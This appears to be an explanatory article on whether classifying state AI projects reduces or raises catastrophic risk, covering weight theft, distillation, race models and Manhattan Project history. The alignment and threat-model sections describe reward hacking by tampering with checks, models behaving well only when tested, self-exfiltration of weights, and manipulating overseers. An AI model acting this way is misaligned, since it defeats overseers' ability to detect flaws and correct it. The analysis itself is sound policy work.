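# Does secrecy make state AI projects safer or more dangerous?

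## What can a state AI project keep secret, and which dangers does that affect?

A state AI project is advanced AI development that a government runs, funds or directs, either in its own facilities or inside a company. A government can classify this work, which legally restricts information about it to people who have a security clearance and need the information for their jobs. Researchers in AI safety and international relations disagree about whether such secrecy makes a catastrophe more or less likely. It may keep dangerous systems away from terrorists and rival states, but it also excludes people who might notice that a system is unsafe or that its owners are abusing it.

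Much of the debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work, and the "frontier", the most capable systems at a given time.

### Forms of state project

A government laboratory with public employees and public computers is at one end of the range of state AI projects. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) analyses a similar arrangement, in which the US government gathers all AGI development into one project under its direct control. The government would not have to take ownership of any company to do this. The Defense Production Act allows the president to compel firms to accept contracts required for national defence and to control the distribution of essential supplies. With those powers, the government might claim so much computing hardware that nobody else could train a frontier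 model. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that it is disputed whether this would be feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

In looser arrangements, the company keeps its owners, staff and commercial products. A ministry may commission a special version of a model, place officials inside the firm, or decide which requests the model should refuse. An arrangement counts as a state project once the government steers what the developers build, so an ordinary software purchase does not qualify.

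The idea has official backers in the United States. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), an essay critical of the comparison.

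### How classification works

The American system is fairly typical. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, officials mark information confidential, secret or top secret according to whether its release would cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. To read it, a person needs a clearance, which the government grants after checking their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. They must also have a "need to know", meaning that the holder of the information has decided their work requires it. The most sensitive programmes add compartments, each with its own list of names, so two cleared engineers in the same building may not be allowed to tell each other what they are working on.

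Someone who breaks these rules can lose their clearance and therefore their job. Under the Espionage Act, they can face ten years in prison for disclosing defence information without authorisation, and a life sentence or, in some cases, death for passing it to a foreign government.

The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The government therefore cannot classify a company's independent discoveries under the order unless it gains control of them through a contract or some other means. The form of a state project matters partly because the government can classify more of the work when it controls more of it.

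### Six things a project can hide

Secrecy involves several separate choices. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) argued that openness varies along more than one dimension, and she distinguished technical information, such as papers, data and source code, from strategic information, such as goals, timelines and the membership of ethics boards. A more detailed division is useful for state projects.

A model's **weights** are the numbers it acquires in training. They are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model on suitable hardware without understanding how its makers produced it.

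**Algorithmic insights** are pieces of knowledge about how to train or run a model better. Researchers take them to new jobs, and rival teams can discover them independently. In 2016, Krakovna thought papers were much less dangerous than code, because an engineer with only the paper would still have to find the right settings by trial and error. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. Turning a published idea into a working program has therefore probably become easier.

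**The level of capability.** A project can hide how good its best system is more easily than a state can hide an air force. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that even open assessments of it are imprecise and often wrong. A government that announces its true level may therefore not be believed.

A state AI project can keep **safety findings and incidents** secret, including test results and records of what went wrong. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), Stan reports on the first case before the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that President Trump set up in October 2026. The case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. If this had happened inside a classified project, outsiders might never have heard of it.

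A state AI project can keep secret **its decisions and who makes them**, such as a decision to train a larger model, give it access to more computers, or change whose instructions it follows. A lawsuit for government records revealed that the US military wanted an AI tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates", according to Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. How often a model refuses orders is a technical setting, but choosing it is also a decision about how much power to give the people who issue those orders.

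**The project's existence** is the hardest of the six secrets to keep at the frontier. Training a leading model takes many specialised chips, a lot of electricity and buildings that satellites can photograph. Well-known researchers also attract notice when they stop publishing. A government might more easily hide one branch of a publicly known programme.

In practice these kinds of secrets overlap. If a project reports that its model found a way around a safeguard, it discloses a flaw, hints at the model's capability and may teach other people the method. A project can publish some kinds of information and withhold others, but separating them takes work.

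### Security and secrecy

Security means preventing theft, while secrecy means controlling who learns what about a project. A project secures its model by keeping the weights on isolated machines, limiting how much data can leave the building and vetting the people with access. It can have either security or secrecy without the other. A developer can lock up its weights and still publish the results of its safety tests, because the results don't give readers a copy of the model. A ministry can hide a project from its own citizens while a foreign intelligence service reads everything on its network.

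The distinction matters because much of the case for state involvement is a case for security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that keeping weights from determined states may be impossible without government help. That finding is a reason for guards, hardened data centres and counter-intelligence, but not for suppressing accident reports.

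Secrecy that protects a project from attack can't be fully separated from secrecy that limits outside checks on it. Hiding a project's layout makes it harder to attack, and each outside reviewer with direct access to a model is one more person a spy can bribe or deceive. Clearances protect the weights but also shrink the pool of people who can check the work.

### Alignment, and why a flaw may stay hidden

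Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody is watching it. This is difficult because developers train the system rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. Training scores the model's outputs and adjusts its weights towards whatever scores well, which can differ from what the developers wanted. For example, if the score for a programming task depends on passing a set of checks, a model can raise it by writing good code or by tampering with the checks, which engineers call reward hacking.

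Such a flaw can survive testing in two ways. The simpler one is that testers look in the wrong place. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, gave an example to the Associated Press for *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If an agent books a flight and a tester checks only that the booking is correct, the tester will miss a serious mistake in the steps that led to it.

The more troubling case is one in which training has produced a system that has an aim its developers did not intend and can tell a test from real use. Behaving well during the test then serves that aim, because it leads the developers to keep the system and give it more access. The deceptive system would earn the same score as a sound one, so training on that score cannot separate them. More capable systems may be better at recognising tests, so a clean result may be weaker evidence for the systems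 on which more depends.

No one knows how often this will happen. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that building safe advanced AI could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. She also explains that trial and error may fail because people who lose control of a system more capable than they are may not get a second attempt.

### Four threat models

A threat model describes who or what causes a catastrophe, and by which steps. Four threat models recur in the argument about secrecy.

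In *misuse after proliferation*, dangerous capabilities spread to more states, groups or individuals, one of which uses them to do harm. Gibbons lists biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, market manipulation and false information among the uses experts fear. The spread can begin with a theft, a leak, a rival's independent discovery or a developer's decision to release a model.

*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct them. It can happen without any malicious human. Hastings-Woodhouse describes several ways it could happen, such as a model copying its own weights to hardware the developer can't reach, speeding up AI research until people cannot follow it, or manipulating its overseers. She stresses that these things could happen during training or internal use, before any public release. A project therefore still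 faces this danger even if it never releases its model.

The third threat is *seizure of power* by those who run the project. People who want to take over a state have usually needed soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. A small group would need far fewer willing people if it had AI systems that did the same work and obeyed only that group. Hastings-Woodhouse lists internal power grabs among the emergencies a government project should plan for. Gibbons sees a similar concentration of power in private companies, and compares the heads of AI companies to an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Government control changes who could seize power but does not remove the danger.

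*A race or war between states* can start from fear alone. Rendall and colleagues argue that if AGI seems likely to bring dominance, each government will worry that its rival is about to pull ahead, and may cut safety work to keep up or strike while it still can. Their example is an AI system that finds a rival's missile submarines, leaving the rival unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because countermeasures might defeat even a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability. Rendall and colleagues reply that even a mistaken fear of a first strike can make a state quick to fire in a crisis.

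Each kind of secret bears on these dangers differently.

| What the project hides | Danger that hiding it may reduce | Danger that hiding it may increase |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Misuse after proliferation | Loss of control, if outside researchers cannot study the model at all |
| Algorithmic insights | Misuse; a rival's rapid catch-up | Loss of control, if safety methods stay secret along with the rest |
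| Level of capability | A race, if rivals would otherwise speed up | A race or war, if rivals assume the worst; seizure of power |
| Safety findings and incidents | Misuse, where a finding doubles as instructions | Loss of control |
| Decisions and decision-makers | Foreign pressure on key staff | Seizure of power |
| Existence of the project | A race, while the secret holds | Seizure of power; war, if a rival discovers the project late |

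### The dispute

Those who favour secrecy argue that a leak cannot be undone. No government can recall copied weights or make a rival forget an idea, and if a system can help its user design a pathogen, a single leak may put that help within reach of anyone who wants it. A state that keeps its methods and progress secret may also hold a longer lead over its nearest rival, and it can use that lead for careful testing. On this view, a classified project gives up some outside scrutiny to avoid a permanent loss, and the state's own security-cleared scientists and inspectors can replace most of that scrutiny.

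Their opponents doubt that insiders can know the system is safe. Alignment is an open research problem, the worst flaws are those that tests miss, and colleagues who share an employer and a deadline tend to share blind spots. Outsiders are also the main check on leaders who might use the system for their own ends. Classification makes it harder for outsiders to find flaws or restrain leaders, and it may not stop the foreign intelligence services it is mainly meant to keep out. Rivals who cannot see how far the project has got may overestimate its progress and race harder.

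### What the public knows in late 2026

Private companies build the leading models that the public knows about, and the US government influences them through contracts, tests and pressure. In July 2025 the Pentagon hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI for national security work, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). In February 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld that designation in September, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026).

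Intelligence agencies have gained a larger role in testing AI models. *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes voluntary tests that the National Security Agency runs under an executive order of June 2026. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House has worked with firms on safety measures that it keeps secret. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department's testing centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

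All this falls well short of state command. On 29 September President Trump signed an order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and leaders of six companies signed an accord on controls and audits. The order puts no obligations on private parties and the accord is voluntary, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which plans a system for companies to report incidents, but Stan writes that its first official meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. In the latest step, on 3 December, officials and companies set dates for the accord, including 31 December for hiring external auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Nationalisation is still only a proposal.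 Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls for it, while the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes it.

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a fully secret state project at the frontier. This is some evidence that the United States has no such project, because journalists there have already won the release of military AI records in court. It is much weaker evidence about China. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but that judgement concerns the government's aims and does not rule out a hidden laboratory.

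## Does secrecy stop dangerous AI from spreading?

Governments classify weapons research mainly to stop others from building the weapon, and most proposals for a secret AI project have the same aim. Whether classification achieves it depends on how the capability would otherwise spread. There are five main routes: someone steals the weights, someone leaks an insight, a researcher takes their knowledge to a new employer, a rival trains its own model on the secret model's outputs, or a rival makes the same discovery independently.

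The danger of a leak also depends on who receives it. A small group planning a cyberattack needs a finished model, which stolen weights provide immediately. An algorithmic insight is of little use to such a group, because turning it into a model takes chips, data and engineers. A rival state has all of these. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that an insight can be worth more to such a recipient than any single model, because it improves every model the recipient later trains. They make an exception for cheap techniques that improve a model after its main training, because a small group could apply these to a model it had downloaded.

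### Stolen weights

Weights are easier to guard than ideas because they are files in known places. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, proposes five security levels for them, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
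| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state cyber agencies on routine operations | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

There is little public evidence about which level developers have reached. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it designed them to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, but not the most capable states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five matching levels for insights, and think most frontier developers might already follow the practices of the lowest two. They believe developers could start on the third now, but might need government help with the top two. Their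 evidence is the judgement of 20 experts, gathered in a May 2025 workshop and follow-up interviews, which cannot replace inspecting a company's defences.

The best-known leaks of complete weight files happened after developers gave the files to people outside their control, and required no espionage. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving approved researchers its LLaMA model, someone posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French company, leaked a version of one of Mistral's models.

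Classification would have prevented leaks of that kind, since a secret project doesn't send its weights to customers. It would also let the government vet everyone with access to them and prosecute anyone who copies them. Against a foreign intelligence service, though, most of the protection comes from technical security, which a company can have without secrecy.

Role-playing exercises suggest that states would try hard to steal AI technology. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as the US and Chinese governments and as AI companies. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events across the games. Players hacked each other's laboratories and bribed employees, and a theft on the final turn could immediately change the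 race. Late in a game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power. The second bloc could then steal what the first had built, sometimes even after the first bloc's companies and government had pooled their defences.

These games are weak evidence about how often real theft would succeed. The designers gave each team a score for cyber power and settled attacks partly with dice, and the findings come from what three facilitators remembered. The more useful finding is that players who knew a rival had a secret project treated it as something to steal, so a government that starts one should expect its secrecy to attract spies. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a centralised American project accordingly calls for a team to prepare for the theft of the project's weights.

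### Leaked insights and departing staff

An insight can be in source code, a slide, a chat message and several people's heads at the same time. Participants in the RAND workshop said the idea behind the transformer, the design used in most current language models, was so compact that someone could have leaked it in a casual conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain insights. The experts they consulted rated getting insights through people as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker.

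Several known cases fit this pattern. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems that held its models. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand files on Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while working with Chinese technology firms.

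Classification is designed to keep insights from spreading. To protect them, RAND mainly recommends dividing them up so that few people know a whole method and few machines hold it, and the compartments of a classified programme do this. At the top two levels, the measures include isolated buildings, shielding against electronic eavesdropping, government vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that these measures would disrupt daily work more than guarding weights does, because a technique is useful only if the engineers who need it can learn it.

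Staff who leave are harder to stop from spreading what they know. California, where many of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that would keep employees from joining a competitor. A classified project can require former staff to keep its secrets for life, but they will still remember which approaches failed and can steer a new employer away from them without disclosing a document.

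The rules can also drive people out. The United States almost always restricts clearances to citizens, and many AI researchers come from abroad. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports that the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, probably in part because of pay. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, even after adjusting for prices. A project that refused to employ Chinese researchers would give some of them a reason to go home. The United States made this mistake in 1950, when it withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. In 1955 it let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme.

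### Copying from a model's outputs

A rival can learn from a model without having its weights by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers, a method usually called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI both compete with the firms they accuse.

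It is uncertain how much a rival gains from distillation. Epoch AI estimates that it may let a developer reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less computing, though probably not ten times less. Smaller copies also perform worse. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions. A model of similar working size that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs scored 62.1%, and the smallest such model scored 33.8%. A lack of data is unlikely to be the obstacle, since about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

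A project that never sells access to its model closes this route almost completely. Secrecy works well here, but the protection comes from withholding the model, which a private company could also do. The project would lose some of that protection if it gave thousands of soldiers and officials access, because a foreign intelligence service might take over any of their accounts.

### Rediscovery and the open-weight lag

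Classification has the least effect on a rival who solves the problem independently, and who may need only to know that a solution exists. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, several other developers built similar models within months, some using several times less computing power for training. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and from limited public information. Epoch AI compares the effect to the four-minute mile, which other runners ran soon after the first showed it was possible.

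The most direct measure of how quickly capability spreads is the delay between the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated that this delay averaged four months from January to May 2026. For each day in that period, it found the last date on which the leading model of the time was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model, on an index that combines many tests. The average rose to six months when Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the earlier leading model's.

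Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their makers tune them harder for the public ones, and companies do not always release their best systems. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks behind the rapid growth of Anthropic's revenue, an ability that is harder to explain by tuning for tests.

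For hacking, which bears more closely on misuse, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that a leading open-weight model was four to seven months behind closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it. AISI also tested the models on a simulated attack against a company network with no active defenders, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured delays of six to ten months.

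CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking. A later finding, the October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, slightly further behind, at six to seven months. The tests and models differ, so these figures don't establish whether the gap is closing.

A secret American project could not have prevented either release, because Z.ai is not bound by American law or classification rules. The company did delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Users can remove such controls once the weights are public. Epoch AI later used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly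 $1,000 each.

These delays occur today, when companies hide many of their methods but announce their results and sell access to their models. A classified project wouldn't announce results or sell access, so rivals might take longer to follow it. A lack of chips might also slow them. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and Epoch AI considers computing the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. A government that wants to slow its rivals can restrict their supply of chips without classifying any research.

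### How long a secret lasts

Suppose a project secretly discovers how to train a model with a tenth of the computing power its rivals would need. If the rivals' own methods become *r* times more efficient each year, they will match its efficiency after *t* years, where *r*^*t* = 10, so *t* = ln 10 / ln *r*.

The value of *r* is disputed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or roughly a threefold gain a year. That estimate measures performance by how well models predict text. Estimates from broader tests of ability have tended to be higher, so the table also gives results for sixfold and sixteenfold annual gains. It also shows how long a smaller, threefold secret would last.

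| Rivals' yearly gain in efficiency | A tenfold advantage lasts | A threefold advantage lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 12 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 7 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 5 months |

The 25-month estimate assumes that nobody leaks the secret and that rivals' computing power stays constant. But the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. If rivals kept up with that growth while also improving their methods threefold a year, their effective computing power would grow fifteenfold a year, and they would match the secret model in about 10 months.

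It also treats progress as smooth. But a tenfold advantage might come from one idea, as with reasoning models, which rivals would either find or not. Some techniques also save more computing in larger training runs, so a rival with few chips may gain less each year than the average suggests.

The calculation also assumes that rivals progress at the same rate whatever the leader reveals, yet part of their progress comes from reading the leader's papers, hiring its staff and copying its outputs. If classification cut the rivals' rate of progress from sixfold to threefold a year, a secret tenfold advantage would last 25 months instead of 15. This is the strongest numerical case for secrecy, but nobody has measured how much classification would slow rivals.

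The table shows how long rivals take to reach the leader's starting level. If the leader improves as fast as they do, its lead in months doesn't shrink. For misuse, the starting level is the right benchmark, because a model that can help someone build a weapon stays dangerous after better models exist. Ten to 25 months could be enough to repair vulnerable software or stockpile vaccines, provided the government warns the people who would do that work.

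### The atomic bomb

The best-documented attempt to keep a dangerous technology from spreading began before the Manhattan Project. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, in case German scientists were reading. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the attempt collapsed. American physicists tried again in 1940 through a committee under Gregory Breit, which asked authors and journals to hold back sensitive papers, and most of them complied.

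One of the withheld results was Enrico Fermi's measurements of graphite. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them, and Fermi showed that very pure graphite would work. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite in early 1941 and concluded that it absorbed too many. The German project relied instead on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which Allied forces and Norwegian saboteurs attacked repeatedly. According to the traditional account, American secrecy kept Germany from building a working reactor, because Fermi's figure would have exposed Bothe's mistake.

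The historian Mark Walker disputes this. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, told the army's weapons office that impurities could explain Bothe's result. The office judged that making graphite pure enough would cost too much and that heavy water would work. If Walker is right, the Germans knew about pure graphite and rejected it because of its cost, so publication might have changed little. Secrecy also failed to stop them from finding the other path to a bomb. In August 1941 Fritz Houtermans worked out that a reactor would produce a new element, now called plutonium, that could serve as an explosive. American physicists were keeping that possibility secret.

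A lack of publications can reveal secret research, as it did in the Soviet Union. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving in the air force, looked through American journals for responses to his work on fission. He found none, and almost nothing on fission from the field's leading physicists. He inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme. Historians disagree about how much the letter mattered, since Soviet agents in Britain had reported on the bomb the year before. But his inference was correct, and an analyst today could similarly infer secret work if a well-known AI group stopped publishing.

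The Manhattan Project kept its secrets from the American public far better than from Soviet intelligence. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and a colleague, Theodore Hall, separately supplied information about its design. Both had official approval to work inside the compartments. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design. It exploded in August 1949, a month after the Central Intelligence Agency had estimated that the most likely date was mid-1953.

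Estimates of the time the spies saved are fairly modest. In 1951, a congressional committee put it at 18 months or more. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated one to two years. Even with the stolen design, the Soviet Union still needed uranium, which it was short of, and the reactors and plants to make plutonium. Without espionage, the American monopoly would probably still have lasted only five or six years from the first test in July 1945.

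Someone who stole AI insights would still need chips to use them, just as the Soviet Union still needed uranium after it stole the bomb design. Stealing the weights would be more like stealing a bomb that could be copied without limit. By this comparison, keeping methods secret delays rivals somewhat while they build up their industry, but theft of the weights would end that delay within a day.

### Does better protection encourage builders?

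Some people doubt that AI should be protected from theft at all. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that each improvement in security makes racing to build AGI a little more attractive. Few would pay to train a model that anyone could steal, because they wouldn't profit from it. But if theft were impossible, the first developer to reach AGI could dominate everyone else, which would give companies and states strong reason to race.

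The post also contains the main evidence against this argument. Its author believes that states could almost certainly steal models from the three biggest laboratories, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the stated aim of building AGI. Investors may expect to profit anyway, because a thief gets one model while the developer keeps its customers, data centres and the team that will build the next one. If weak security hasn't discouraged investment on that scale, somewhat better security probably won't increase it much.

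The author concedes that the case for security is much stronger if misuse is the main worry. A terrorist who steals a model does not care whether its developer recovers the cost of training. Leaving weights exposed in order to discourage investors would give the finished system to people who would misuse it.

The objection is stronger when a state seeks dominance. Such a state wants to be the only one with the technology, and a project that nobody can copy or steal from offers that. It might spend more or start sooner if it believed it could keep its secrets, and its rivals might respond by doing the same.

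## Does hiding progress calm or sharpen a race between states?

When a state classifies its AI work, it affects how hard its rivals compete as well as what they can copy. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) argues that sharing methods makes a race more dangerous. If all developers have the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they differ mostly in computing power and data. More developers can then build systems close to the best, and the leader's advantage shrinks.

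A leader with a small advantage may be unable to pause without losing it. Bostrom imagines a project that needs six months to design, install and test a way of controlling its system, and can begin only when the rest of the system works. If a rival is less than six months behind, the project loses its lead by doing this work. The new leader may be less careful, and the more competitors there are, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without safeguards. Open-weight models currently trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months, so a six-month pause would use up most or all of that lead.

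The leader may also be unable to accept a safer but weaker system. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A project far ahead of everyone else could use the slow version until it agreed on limits with other states or found a safeguard that slowed the AI less, but a project in a close race would lose if it did the same.

This is a case for hiding methods. Bostrom was less certain about hiding a project's progress. He thought revealing capability might make the race closer, and that openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good.

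### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of what happens when competitors learn each other's capabilities. A journal version followed in 2016. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, then extended the model to races in which luck also matters. With two states, it has these parts:

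- **Capability (*x*)** is a state's research strength. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, with every value equally likely.
- **Safety (*s*)** is a number between 0 and 1 that each state chooses. The winner's technology works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- **Performance** is *x* − *s*, so each unit of safety costs a unit of performance.
- **Enmity (*η*)** is how much a state minds losing, from 0 to 1. A state values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's success at 1 − *η*. At *η* = 1, it minds the rival's success as much as a disaster.
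- **Decisiveness (*m*)** is how reliably the better performer wins.

If a state's performance exceeds its rival's by *d*, its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*md*)), where *m* is how strongly the lead affects the outcome. At *m* = 0, each state has an even chance regardless of performance. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62% of the time at *m* = 5, 73% at *m* = 10 and 99% at *m* = 50.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much closer extra effort would bring a bomb. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have one, and spending began to produce progress more predictably.

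The models include two main information conditions. Under private information, each state knows its own capability but only the range its rival's could fall in. Under public information, each knows both capabilities.

### When the better performer always wins

The arithmetic is simplest in a fully decisive race, where even a tiny lead in performance guarantees victory. Suppose capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. The rival would then win with a system that works with probability of about *s* − Δ. By letting the leader win, it would get (1 − *η*)*s*. Overtaking pays only if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *η*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*η*. The leader therefore chooses the highest level of safety at which its rival has no reason to overtake:

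*s* = min(1, Δ/*η*)

Under private information, a state cannot adjust its safety to a gap it cannot see. If it cuts safety slightly, it beats a few rivals who would otherwise have narrowly beaten it, but it also makes a disaster more likely in every race it would have won anyway. Armstrong and colleagues find the point at which this gain and loss balance:

*s* = min(1, *x*/(1 + *η*))

The table applies both formulas to a leader with capability 0.9 when enmity is 0.9.

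| Rival's capability | Gap (Δ) | Leader's safety, private information | Leader's safety, public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 1.00 |

Against the closest rival, public information raises the chance of disaster from 53% to 89%, because each state can see that a small cut in safety would put it in front, and they keep undercutting each other. Against a rival at 0.3, public information lowers the chance of disaster from 53% to 33%. Under secrecy, the leader doesn't know that it has room to be careful, so it races as if its rival were stronger.

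Secrecy and openness are equally safe when the rival's capability is 1/(1 + *η*) of the leader's, where *η* is enmity. This is about 53% when enmity is 0.9. Secrecy is safer if the rival is stronger than that, and openness is safer if it is weaker.

This complicates Bostrom's argument. If classification keeps rivals from copying a project's methods, it widens the gap between them, and when the gap is wide, both sides are safer knowing its size. A state that has protected its methods well may therefore have good reason to show its rivals how far ahead it is, provided they believe the evidence and can't learn the methods from it.

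### Average risk and the role of luck

Before a race begins, nobody knows how close the rivals will be, so the overall comparison depends on an average over all possible capabilities, which varies with *μ*. Safety can lower a state's performance by at most one unit, so when *μ* is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a state could gain by taking fewer precautions. The next table gives the average chance of disaster in a fully decisive race with enmity of 0.9, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

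| Maximum capability (*μ*) | Neither state knows any capability | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

As *μ* grows, secrecy becomes safer than openness. Under private information, a winner takes large risks only if its own capability is low, and in a two-state race this requires both states to have drawn low numbers. The chance of that falls with the square of *μ*. Under public information the danger comes from the two states being close together, and the chance of that falls only in proportion to *μ*. For *μ* of at least 1 + *η*, the private risk is (1 + *η*)²/(3*μ*²) and the public risk is *η*/*μ* − *η*²/(3*μ*²). Public information is then the riskier condition whenever

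*μ* > ((1 + *η*)² + *η*²) / (3*η*)

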